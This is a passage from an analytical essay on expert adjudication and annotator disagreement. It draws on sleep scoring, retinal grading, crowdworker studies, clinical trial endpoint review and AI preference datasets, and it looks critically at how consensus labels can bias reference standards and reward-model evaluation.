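The most detailed account of which disputes remain after adjudication comes from sleep medicine. A sleep recording tracks brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone through the night. Technologists divide it into 30-second windows and classify each one as waking, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep.

In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) first recorded 106 minutes of discussion among three technologists in a hospital meeting room. The technologists mostly discussed the scoring guidelines, and some disputes ended as soon as someone adjusted the display. But they also joked about one another's grading styles, and the discussion was sometimes skewed towards the most dominant members or those who seemed most expert. Perceived experience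 and skill in arguing still seemed to matter when the same three met by video with a moderator.

In the main study, the researchers therefore had the experts communicate in writing and hid their identities from one another. This was a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is an observation of one panel. Nobody compared panels that knew who was speaking with panels that didn't.

In the main study, 36 experts formed twelve panels of three, and each panel classified one patient's night. Three of the patients were healthy, and three each had Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and sleep apnea. The experts first worked alone, then took turns reviewing every window on which their panel disagreed. Each expert's turn counted as one round. The reviewer saw the others' latest labels and reasons under pseudonyms, chose a label again, and had to cite at least one of 36 rules drawn from the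 guidelines.

Of the 10,349 windows, 4,543 (44%) had some disagreement at the start. Three rounds settled 2,876 of these and left 1,667 unresolved (37% of the disputes and 16% of all windows).

Schaekermann and colleagues then estimated which circumstances were associated with a dispute staying unresolved. The table converts some of their results into odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of staying unresolved were twice as high, other things being equal, and a ratio below 1 means the panel was more likely to reach agreement.

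| Circumstance | Odds of staying unresolved, multiplied by |
| --- | --- |
| Only some members cited slow-wave activity, the large slow waves of deep sleep | 167 |
| Only some cited low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity | 8.7 |
| The patient had Parkinson's disease | 2.5 |
| Only some had switched on a frequency filter | 2.3 |
| Members differed in years of experience | 1.8 |
| The signal changed more than usual within the window | 1.7 |
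| The signal was more complex than usual overall | 0.57 |
| Only some held the main professional credential | 0.39 |

Experts who use different filters may disagree because the same signal looks different to each of them, so the researchers suggest letting each expert view the recording with a colleague's filter settings. The result for credentials is harder to explain. The experts couldn't see one another's credentials, so they weren't deferring to a title, but people with less training may have been readier to change their minds.

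The largest figures by far concern the evidence that the experts cited, and the researchers conclude that differences in this evidence best explain why disputes persist. That conclusion needs some caution because each expert had to cite a rule supporting the chosen stage, and different stages have different rules. Two experts who end on different stages will therefore usually cite different features, whatever caused the dispute. The figure of 167 partly describes an unresolved dispute, so it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast made before the discussion.

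*Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of two experts labeling the same window of a sleep recording differently. One labels it as waking because the patient blinks and shows no alpha rhythm, a brain wave typical of relaxed waking. The other labels it as light sleep because an alpha rhythm has given way to weaker, mixed activity. Both apply a real rule, but they disagree about what the signal contains.

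That paper reports a pilot with six panels. Experts who cited sleep spindles or K-complexes, two brief and distinctive wave patterns, were more likely to change their labels, while those who cited low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity were more likely to keep them. This may be because pointing out a brief pattern that a colleague missed is easier than agreeing on how to describe diffuse background activity.

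The share of sleep classed as REM also fell after adjudication, with changes ranging from a drop of 7.5% to a rise of 1.4%. Doctors use this share to assess several disorders, and a return to normal amounts of REM can be a sign that treatment for sleep apnea is working. The experts said they trusted the adjudicated record more than their own first pass. But the study had no independent measure of the patients' true sleep stages, so we don't know whether the lower share is more accurate. The researchers also tested two other sleep measures. If adjudication affected none of the three, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 14% chance of at least one apparently significant change.

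Fatigue may have contributed to the results, though nobody measured it. Each panel had an average of 379 disputed windows, and the researchers estimated that an expert's first pass and review would take about three hours together. That leaves less than 30 seconds per disputed window, even if the first pass took no time. The order of turns could also have mattered. Each expert reviewed the disputes only once, so if the first two had come to agree, the third alone determined whether the case closed. Who went third depended on availability, and the analysis does not isolate the effect of order.

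### Whether another panel would agree

Each recording in the sleep study had only one panel, so the study can't show whether a second panel would have given the same final answers. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019) compared panels in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*. Five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 retinal photographs. One panel settled its disagreements in person and served as the baseline. In the other four, the specialists worked remotely and took turns reviewing each disputed photograph until they agreed.

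| Panel | Weighted kappa against the in-person panel |
| --- | --- |
| Remote, overall grade only | 0.948 |
| Remote, overall grade only | 0.943 |
| Remote, with a checklist of features | 0.921 |
| Remote, with a checklist of features | 0.963 |

Agreement between panels is much better evidence than agreement within one panel, because a dominant specialist or the order of speaking on one panel could not influence the others. Whatever their group dynamics, the panels mostly reached the same conclusions. The checklist also helped panels reach agreement in fewer rounds without an obvious loss of reliability.

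The kappas slightly overstate agreement, because with this weighting two panels can differ by one grade on a fair number of photographs and still score highly. The specialists also shared a profession and a grading scale, so they could have shared a mistaken convention. But replacing one of these panels with another would produce almost the same dataset.

The two studies used different stopping rules, so their results don't show that adjudication fails for sleep and works for eyes. The sleep experts stopped after three rounds, while the retina panels continued until no disputes remained, which guaranteed complete agreement. To compare the tasks fairly, several panels would have to score the same sleep recordings.

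### Crowdworkers on facts and on sarcasm

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared a factual task with a more subjective one. Some crowdworkers used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Others decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, without a formal definition of sarcasm. Workers disagreed more about sarcasm from the start.

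The researchers formed groups of three with one dissenter each, although some groups later lost a member. Workers gave reasons in a text chat under pseudonyms, over two rounds. Each then chose a final label without seeing the others' choices, and could answer "irresolvable" instead. This was a good safeguard against giving in for the sake of peace, but workers still had a reason to converge because they could earn a 50-cent bonus for each case on which the whole group gave the correct answer.

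The reasons workers gave for their disagreement predicted whether a group would settle, while the type of task did not clearly predict it. If everyone in a group said that the answer depended on personal taste, the odds of a resolution were about a ninth of what they were if nobody said so. The odds also fell to less than a quarter when everyone blamed a vague definition, or when everyone blamed contradictory evidence in the text. One worker changed sides on a review after rereading it and realizing that it was a joke. So a single task can contain some disputes that discussion settles and others that it doesn't.

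However, workers chose these reasons after the discussion, and someone who had just failed to persuade two strangers might well decide that the matter was one of taste. The association is real, but it may arise partly because failing to agree led workers to choose that explanation.

On 25 sentences with official answers, workers who discussed their disagreements became significantly more accurate. Two smaller groups reconsidered their answers without discussion, and neither improved detectably, even though one could see how others had voted. This suggests that the arguments improved accuracy, since seeing the votes wasn't enough. The arguments may also help people who weren't part of the discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, Schaekermann's doctoral thesis, reports an experiment in which ten general doctors diagnosed difficult cases more accurately after reading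 specialists' deliberations.

Schaekermann and colleagues also claim that their procedure discouraged workers from following the majority. They base this on 136 groups that began two against one, about half of which settled on the majority's answer. But the other half includes groups that never agreed as well as groups that settled on the minority's answer, so majority wins could still be far more common than minority wins.

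Groups in which one person wrote much more than the others were more likely to reach agreement, and more likely to agree on the correct answer. Sometimes the dominant member has found the relevant phrase, so dominance doesn't always distort the result. The risk is greater when there is no such phrase, as in the driving case, because the others can't check whether the dominant member is right.

Chen and Zhang (2023) provide a comparison closer to preference data. In *Judgment Sieve*, they separate uncertainty about an ambiguous item from disagreement between people, and use discussion only for the disagreement. Among the most uncertain cases, discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% when people rated how similar two words were, but by only 11.2% when they rated how toxic an online comment was. We would expect a smaller reduction for toxicity, because judging it involves deciding what people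 should have to tolerate. But the comparison covers only two tasks, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

### Two adjudicators on the same medical answer

Adjudication often looks final only because a single adjudicator sees each case. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) gave some disputed cases to two adjudicators. They collected 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections and split each response into short sections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers marked the sections that contained errors. GPT-5, acting as an AI judge, then checked the same sections.

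This produced 834 sections for adjudication. The annotators had disagreed about 402 of them. In another 389, only GPT-5 had reported an error, so a panel that discussed only its own disagreements would not have discussed them. Most of the remaining sections contained errors that the researchers had planted and everyone had missed. General practitioners adjudicated all 834 sections, and professional fact-checkers separately adjudicated the same sections by looking for published evidence.

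| Two adjudicators, judging separately | General practitioners | Fact-checkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sections judged by two people | 114 | 203 |
| Both found an error | 90 | 118 |
| Both found no error | 2 | 19 |
| They disagreed | 22 (19%) | 66 (33%) |

The doctors agreed on 81% of their sections, but they reported errors so often that two people choosing at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 80%. The two professions differed on about 27% of comparisons, and in those cases the doctors were more often the ones who saw an error.

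The adjudicators did not discuss cases with one another, but comments clearly influenced them. Each doctor first judged a section alone, then read comments from annotators or GPT-5 explaining what might be wrong with it. In 12% of judgments, the doctor initially said the question needed more research. After reading the comments, nearly all of these doctors reported an error. About a third of those who had initially seen no error also changed their minds. Many of the comments were presumably right, and showing them is a reasonable way to point out overlooked mistakes. But Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive but false comment could mislead an adjudicator. Their scoring rule adds to that risk because it counts an error if the doctor reported one before or after reading the comments, so comments could add errors to the dataset but not remove them.

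Qualified people disagreed about many of the disputed sections, even though these were questions of medical fact, for which published evidence often exists. Some of this disagreement came from the breadth of the word "error", since adjudicators also considered missing information and faulty citations. Some may have come from slips or tiredness, which the researchers say they can't distinguish from real disagreement, though they limited participants to four tasks per batch to reduce fatigue. The rates apply only to sections that somebody had reason to doubt, so two doctors would probably agree much more often on an ordinary section.

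### What agreement after discussion is evidence of

On a factual question, agreement reached through discussion is good evidence when the members judged separately first and then pointed to something the others could check. The crowdworkers who cited the definition of "living somewhere" did this, and their accuracy improved. The evidence is stronger when separate panels agree, as the retina panels did, and stronger still when a later test confirms the answer. But a panel can agree completely and still be wrong if it never had access to the relevant fact.

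The rate at which disputes end is much weaker evidence. Suppose one member of a panel disagrees with the other two, and in each round there is a 30% chance that this person gives in without being persuaded. After three rounds, the panel will have settled

1 − 0.7³ = 1 − 0.343 = 65.7%

of its disputes although nobody has learned anything. The sleep panels settled 63% of theirs. They had to justify their labels with rules and there is no sign that they simply gave in, but the settlement rate alone could not rule it out.

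Discussion is also useful when people disagree about values. It can correct a misreading, show that two people were imagining different situations, or raise a consideration that changes someone's mind. None of the experiments above tests how often such changes last in a dispute purely about values, so any estimate would be a guess. Evidence from public forums on political questions suggests that many value disputes end before discussion can have these effects. *Working Through Disagreement in Deliberative Forums* (2013) finds that participants often moved quickly from a disputed issue to another topic and rarely explored their differences in detail.

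If the ten annotators in the driving case all voted for A after a meeting, the builders would know that the group could accept A, but not whether the four who had cared most about strangers on the road now cared less. They could find out more by asking each annotator to choose again in private, preferably some days later, and by giving the same question to a second group that had never met the first. If the second group settled on B, the builders would learn more from the first group's unanimous vote about its members than about the two responses.

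## What goes wrong when a consensus is treated as the truth

Once a panel has agreed on an answer, researchers use it as a reference standard, for example to judge whether a drug works or how accurate a new test is. A test that contradicts the agreed answer counts as wrong even when the panel made the mistake. Developers use consensus labels the same way when they score a reward model by how often it prefers the "chosen" response.

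Errors in a reference standard can make a test look worse or better than it is. If the standard is a panel that is wrong about one patient in ten, a perfect test will score only 90% against it, while a test that makes exactly the panel's mistakes will score 100%.

### Errors that shrink a real difference

In the colitis example, doctors' mistakes reduced a true difference of 20 percentage points to 14. To see why, suppose 100 patients take a placebo and 100 take the drug. The doctors miss ulcers in 15% of the patients who have them and report ulcers in 15% of those who don't.

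| | Placebo group | Drug group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who have ulcers | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Ulcers the doctors correctly report | 42.5 | 25.5 | 17 |
| False alarms | 7.5 | 10.5 | −3 |
| All reported ulcers | 50 | 36 | 14 |

The placebo group has more ulcers to miss, which lowers the measured difference by 3 points. The drug group has more patients without ulcers who can be wrongly diagnosed with one, which lowers it by another 3. The measured difference is therefore 20 × (1 − 0.15 − 0.15), or 14 points. If both error rates were 5%, it would be 18.

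This calculation, which Kahan and colleagues use, assumes the same error rates in both groups. That is reasonable when the doctors don't know who took the drug, but if they know, their errors can also create a false difference between the groups. Suppose the drug does nothing and half of each group has ulcers, but doctors who hope the drug works miss 15% of the ulcers in the drug group only. The trial will then show a benefit of 7.5 percentage points.

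Annotator errors can shrink the measured lead of one AI assistant over another. If people prefer assistant X to assistant Y on 60% of prompts, and annotators record the wrong choice 15% of the time, X will win only 57% of the labels. Its lead shrinks from 20 points to 14. When annotators disagree because their values differ, majority voting widens the lead instead.

### Forcing a yes or no

Jenniskens and colleagues (2019), in *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias*, simulated expert panels whose diagnoses were used to measure the accuracy of a new test. The panels had to classify every patient as either ill or healthy, even when the evidence left real doubt. Forcing a choice in these uncertain cases biased the estimate of the test's accuracy. The size and direction of the bias depended on how common the disease was, how good the panel's evidence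 was and how accurate the new test really was.

Suppose 100 patients have identical results on every existing test, and 60 of them have the disease. The panel can't tell them apart, so it calls all 100 ill. A perfect new test flags the 60 and clears the other 40. Scored against the panel, the test seems to have missed 40% of the cases. The experts reasoned correctly from the evidence they had, but they had to record "ill" when the best answer was a 60% chance of disease.

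Asking experts for probabilities doesn't solve the problem if researchers later convert their answers into a yes or no. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) simulated 1,944 scenarios, each a thousand times. In every scenario, the experts estimated each patient's probability of disease from the results of four imperfect tests. The researchers then combined the estimates and applied a cut-off to classify each patient as diseased or not.

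In one scenario, 40% of the patients were ill, each of the four tests was right 70% of the time, and anyone with an estimated probability of disease above 20% counted as ill. A new test that actually detected 75% of cases appeared to detect 59%. The low cut-off accounts for much of this. When two of the four tests are positive and two are negative, the results cancel out and the patient's probability of disease is still 40%. The panel therefore counts all these patients as ill, although most are healthy. Even if the experts calculated every probability perfectly, about 36% of the patients they labelled ill would not have the disease.

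That scenario had ten experts, and on average a panel of ten did no better than a panel of two. This makes sense, because the experts all looked at the same four test results, so an extra expert added no evidence. More accurate tests did reduce the bias. Likewise, in the driving case, a hundred more annotators could not find out why the father got lost. Neither simulation shows that keeping the probabilities throughout the analysis would remove the bias, and Jenniskens and colleagues say that this needs testing on real patients.

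Real panels also simplify their answers to agree. Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, asked three experts to diagnose 11 patients with suspected brain disease. If an expert thought a patient had both Alzheimer's disease and vascular disease, the researchers counted the answer as whichever of the two made agreement easier. As a result, anyone who later tests a blood marker for Alzheimer's against these diagnoses won't know which cases were mixed.

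A consensus label loses information about the ten annotators in the driving case when it turns their six-to-four split into "A is better". Information can also disappear before anyone combines the votes, if annotators who would accept either response have to pick one. Six votes for A and four for B could come from ten people who all feel strongly, or from two who insist on A and eight who would accept either and happen to divide evenly. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish such cases, however many of them researchers collect. The final version of the paper reports that in experiments on 11 rating tasks, using forced choices to select an AI judge led to judges that performed up to 31% worse.

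### Checking only the disputed cases

Laboratories that evaluate a new test often compare it with an established one, then run a third test on the specimens where the two disagree. Correcting the results according to the third test is called discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect reference, notes that experts typically advise against this method because its estimates are biased.

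Suppose the new test and the established one agree on 900 of 1,000 specimens. The third test can turn some of the 100 disagreements into agreements, but it cannot turn agreements into disagreements, so the new test's score cannot fall below 90%. Even if a coin toss replaced the third test, the score would rise to about 95%. Any specimen that both tests got wrong stays among the 900 and counts as a success. Some researchers also retest a sample of the specimens on which the first two tests agree, which can reveal shared errors, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues consider it unclear whether this removes enough of the bias.

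*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (Tai, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compares a new test for 22 viruses and bacteria with an established one. Across 1,482 specimens from patients with symptoms and 240 archived ones, the two tests gave 86 conflicting results. A third test agreed with the new test in 55 of these and with the established one in 31.

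Tai and colleagues reported those 55 results but reclassified none of the 86, even though the new system's manufacturer had funded the study and would have benefited from counting the 55 as the competitor's mistakes. They pointed out that they had used the third test only on disputed specimens, that it has blind spots of its own, and that the specimens had been stored longer by then.

Reclassifying would have raised the new system's detection rate for rhinoviruses and enteroviruses, which include common cold viruses. Among patients with symptoms, the new system detected 172 of the 188 infections that the established one had found, or 91.5%. The third test found a virus in only 3 of the 16 apparent misses. If Tai and colleagues had used the third test's result wherever the two systems disagreed about these viruses, the figure would have been 174 of 177, or 98.3%. That may be closer to the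 truth, but the study can't show that it is.

A related mistake in clinical trials is to have specialists review only the events that local doctors suspect. This misses more events but produces fewer false alarms, because a false alarm requires both the doctor and the specialist to be wrong. The table shows the net effect on a true difference of 20 points if local doctors err 10% of the time in each direction, specialists err 5% of the time, and their errors are independent.

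| Who decides | False alarms | Missed events | Difference the trial shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local doctor alone | 10% | 10% | 16 points |
| Specialist reviews suspected events only | 0.5% | 14.5% | 17 points |
| Specialist reviews everyone | 5% | 5% | 18 points |

When specialists review only the suspected events, they provide half the improvement they could have. Kahan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which local doctors send the specialists every case except those they can definitely rule out. This saves less work, and it helps only if the doctors can recognize the clear negatives.

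A developer has the same problem if staff recheck only the pairs where a reward model disagrees with the human labels. Every label they change to match the model raises the model's score, and nobody rechecks the pairs where the annotators and the model chose the same bad response.

### When the panel sees the result under test

A panel can also make a test look more accurate than it is by relying on its results. Suppose a new blood test for dementia gives a random yes or no. The experts don't know this, and they follow it in the 30% of cases where they are unsure. They will agree with the test in all of those cases and in half of the others, so it will appear to be 65% accurate. Researchers call this incorporation bias, because the reference standard incorporates the result it is supposed to check.

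Handels and colleagues designed their panel to avoid this. The experts saw each patient's history, examinations, a brain scan and two years of follow-up, but not the biomarkers that researchers might later want to evaluate, such as proteins in the spinal fluid. This precaution could not fully prevent the problem, because the experts needed each patient's initial information to judge decline and had already made a diagnosis from it. They rated the influence of that first diagnosis on the later one at an average of 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 10.

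When these experts met to settle their differences, their agreement on the later diagnoses rose from 52% to 94%, but their average confidence stayed at 85%. These figures are rough because they come from only three experts and 11 patients, and they don't show whether the agreed diagnoses were more accurate.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on annotators who see an AI model's answer first. In it, 410 crowdworkers labelled excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. The New York excerpts were about COVID-19 and vaccination, and workers could apply any of 20 labels to them, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

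The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against the human ones using F1, which penalizes both missing and superfluous labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against the workers who had seen its suggestions in a list, although its labels were the same in both cases. The way the interface presented the suggestions also mattered. Without help, all five workers chose only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When the interface highlighted those labels in advance, all five chose 38% of them.

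Some of the suggestions may have been good and overlooked by the unaided workers. The experiment has no independent answer key to check this against, and workers who saw suggestions passed the researchers' attention checks about as often as the others. But the 0.79 is useless as a measure of GPT-4's accuracy, and the rise in agreement is weak evidence of quality when everyone has seen the same suggestions. The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the community. Unaided workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, and workers who saw the list applied it to 19.

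The equivalent in preference data would be to show annotators an AI judge's choice before they make their own, then report how well the judge agrees with people. Recording each annotator's choice before showing them the judge's is safer, because the first choice remains available as an independent check.

### Trials that gave the same result without adjudication

Despite all these ways to go wrong, trial results mostly don't change much when a committee reviews the outcomes. The ADVANCE trial tested a blood pressure treatment and, separately, strict blood sugar control in 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes. Doctors at 215 sites reported heart attacks, strokes, deaths from cardiovascular disease, and new or worsening kidney and eye damage. A committee that did not know who had received which treatment reviewed these reports and searched the trial's records for events the doctors had missed.

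*Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process* (Hata, Arima and colleagues, 2013) compared the results before and after this review. The doctors had reported events for 2,443 participants. The committee confirmed events for 2,077 of them (85%), rejected them for 366, and added 48 other participants.

| | Doctors' reports | Committee's decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants with an event | 2,443 | 2,125 |
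| Risk reduction from blood pressure treatment (95% confidence interval) | 8% (−1% to 15%) | 9% (0% to 17%) |
| Risk reduction from strict blood sugar control (95% confidence interval) | 8% (1% to 15%) | 10% (2% to 18%) |

The review probably cost more than a million dollars, and Hata and colleagues reasonably question whether it was worth the money scientifically.

The estimates hardly changed because the mistakes seem to have been split about equally between the two groups. A rough calculation for the blood pressure treatment shows the effect. If the groups were equal in size and the treated one had 8% fewer events, the 2,443 reports would divide into about 1,171 and 1,272. Removing half of the 366 rejected reports from each group and adding half of the 48 new cases to each leaves about 1,012 and 1,113, a reduction of 9%. The estimated reduction changes by one percentage point, even though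 more than 400 participants have a different label.

The result is also consistent with the formula for shrinkage. The committee overturned 15% of the doctors' reports, but the doctors had wrongly reported an event for only about 4% of the roughly 9,000 participants who, according to the committee, had none. They had missed about 2% of the real events. If the committee was right, the doctors' errors would have shrunk a true difference by only about 6%.

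Other trials have given results similar to ADVANCE's. In *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022) pooled 14 trials and compared the treatment effects estimated with and without adjudication. The ratio between the two was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.10), where 1 means no difference. They also cite *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016), which covered 47 trials from all areas of medicine and found a ratio of 1.00. Another 74 trials might have qualified for the stroke analysis but did not provide the necessary information. Still, the agreement between these reviews is good evidence that adjudication seldom changes the main result of a trial.

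Adjudication matters more when the outcome is harder to judge. New heart attacks were difficult to diagnose in PURSUIT, a trial in people who already had an acute heart condition, and Hata and colleagues note that adjudication importantly changed the estimate of the treatment's effect. In ENOS, a stroke trial, local doctors and adjudicators agreed only 54% of the time (kappa 0.31) on how likely it was that the treatment had caused a patient's serious complication.

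It also matters whether the errors favour one side. Godolphin and colleagues describe simulations in which the doctors' mistakes favoured one treatment, and mislabelling roughly 2% to 6% of participants was enough to change a trial's result. When the mistakes were random, it took far more of them to change the result of a trial of 5,000 people. In one scenario, the doctors had to misclassify 64.9% of the events.

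### Stable averages and preference labels

An average over preference labels can be just as stable. Suppose a dataset contains 100 questions like the one about the father's keys. On 50 of them, 60% of people prefer the more cautious response, and on the other 50, 60% prefer the less cautious one. People therefore choose the more cautious response half the time overall. If builders keep only the majority's answer to each question, half the labels still favor the more cautious response. A developer who checked only this average would conclude that the consensus labels had changed nothing, although they omit the choice of 40% of people on every question.

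Errors that cancel out would hardly matter in a clinical trial, because its main result is an average, which can be right even if some participants are wrongly recorded as having had a stroke. But a reward model trains on individual pairs. If the wrong response is marked "chosen" on a question about driving, an opposite mistake on a question about medication doesn't correct it.

Errors in preference data are also less likely to cancel out than errors in a clinical trial. In a trial, chance decides who gets the drug, and the people who judge the outcomes often don't know who got it. Annotators can see how confident each response sounds, and Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone can hide errors. When annotators compare an assertive assistant with a cautious one, the errors they miss for this reason would mostly help the assertive one. The simulations suggest that a small number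 of one-sided errors can mislead a trial, though nobody has shown that the same percentages apply to preference data.

Another advantage of the trials is that the doctors and the committee in ADVANCE were trying to establish the same fact, such as whether a patient had had a stroke, so it makes sense to ask how often the doctors were wrong. But the formula has no term for the votes of the four annotators who put the safety of strangers first.

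## Why people disagree about AI responses

Votes like those four account for only part of the disagreement in real preference data. Annotators also disagree about how long an answer should be or what an unclear prompt meant, and some may have no settled preference. The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who examined the individual judgments behind two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref.

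### What annotators disagree about

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four people from a pool of 189 online workers judged each pair, choosing one response or a tie and marking any preference as slight or significant. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues inferred each preference from the difference between the scores an annotator gave the two responses.

"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" classifies a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This describes 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. If there must be significant preferences on both sides, the shares are 11% and 15%. Overall, annotators agreed less in MultiPref, where the weighted kappa is 0.268, than in HelpSteer2, where it is 0.389.

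The 39% is less striking than it looks, because one dissenter in four is enough. Suppose all annotators shared the same preferences but each picked the wrong response by accident 10% of the time. Four annotators would still split on

1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ = 34%

of pairs, although some of these splits would involve only slight preferences and so wouldn't count. The share of diverging pairs therefore can't tell us why people diverge.

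Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed with one another.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
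| Length | Advice on a gold or silver necklace as a gift, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in writing | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | A simpler or more technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | A question about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
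| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled sum that one response attempts and the other does not | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two ways of rejecting the premise that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | The wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

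The columns add up to 161% and 162% because one pair can have several causes. If a long response complies and a short one refuses, the pair belongs in at least two rows.

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. A person in a hurry and a person who enjoys detail can both be right about which necklace answer suits them, so it would be a stretch to call this a difference in values. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends the word "variation" for such cases, because "disagreement" implies that the two views can't both be right.

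Disagreements about refusals come closer to moral disagreement. An annotator comparing the two answers about pets has to decide whether hitting an animal is ever acceptable and whether an assistant should discuss it. The four refusal categories cover 25% to 45% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 4% to 8% of those in HelpSteer2, depending on how much the categories overlap. That is roughly 10% to 18% of all pairs in MultiPref and 1% to 2% in HelpSteer2. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from a collection that Anthropic made to study harmful requests, which probably explains much of the gap. The share of disagreement that reflects values therefore depends heavily on which prompts a dataset's builders choose.

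These figures could be too high, because some refusals raise no moral issue, such as declining to attempt a garbled sum. They could also be too low, because the driving case has no obvious row in the table. Neither response refuses, and a coder might well file the dispute under "unclear task" because the user doesn't say why the father got lost.

Zhang and colleagues' view that annotator errors explain little of the disagreement is plausible, but their method doesn't really test it. They inferred the causes without asking the annotators, and they have no row for annotators' slips. Their "errors" row covers mistakes in the AI's response, which one annotator may have missed and another may have thought trivial. If an annotator clicked the wrong button, the resulting disagreement could easily be counted under "length", because nearly any two responses differ in length.

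The samples are also small. A frequency of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points with 100 pairs and 11 points with 50. The coders agreed moderately on the full set of causes for a pair, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

### Votes with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues question a more basic assumption, usually made by people who want to preserve disagreement, that each vote expresses a preference worth preserving. If some votes express no preference, both a majority vote and a dataset that records every dissent count noise as evidence.

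In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers on some issues were almost unrelated. People often answer survey questions to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the results can change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer given without an opinion a non-attitude.

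Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people make different choices about a treatment when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", although the facts are the same. A constructed preference still carries some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible.

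Ghafouri and colleagues take their first evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people rate AI responses during conversations. Some people had rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, and in 44 cases the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could reasonably find that answer either balanced or evasive.

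The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as the result of inattention or confusion about the task, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. They acknowledge that they looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the 57% figure doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels. They also decided what counted as a non-attitude partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that category.

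The researchers also matched messages without considering the rest of the conversation. One person rated the same "You're welcome" message at both 100 and 50, which might make sense if the advice before it was good in one conversation and poor in the other. Indifference to greetings is also weak evidence of indifference to moral questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes.

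The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. It includes three pairs of prompts meant to make the same request in different words. The same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons and were within 15 points in 70.8%. The most extreme annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version. This is good evidence that wording can matter a lot to some people, but it rests on three pairs and a single researcher's judgment that they were equivalent. The average ratings of the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so perhaps annotators saw a difference that the researcher didn't.

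Removing inconsistent annotators can change the majority's verdict. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and keeping only the more consistent annotators changed the verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise is biased towards permissiveness.

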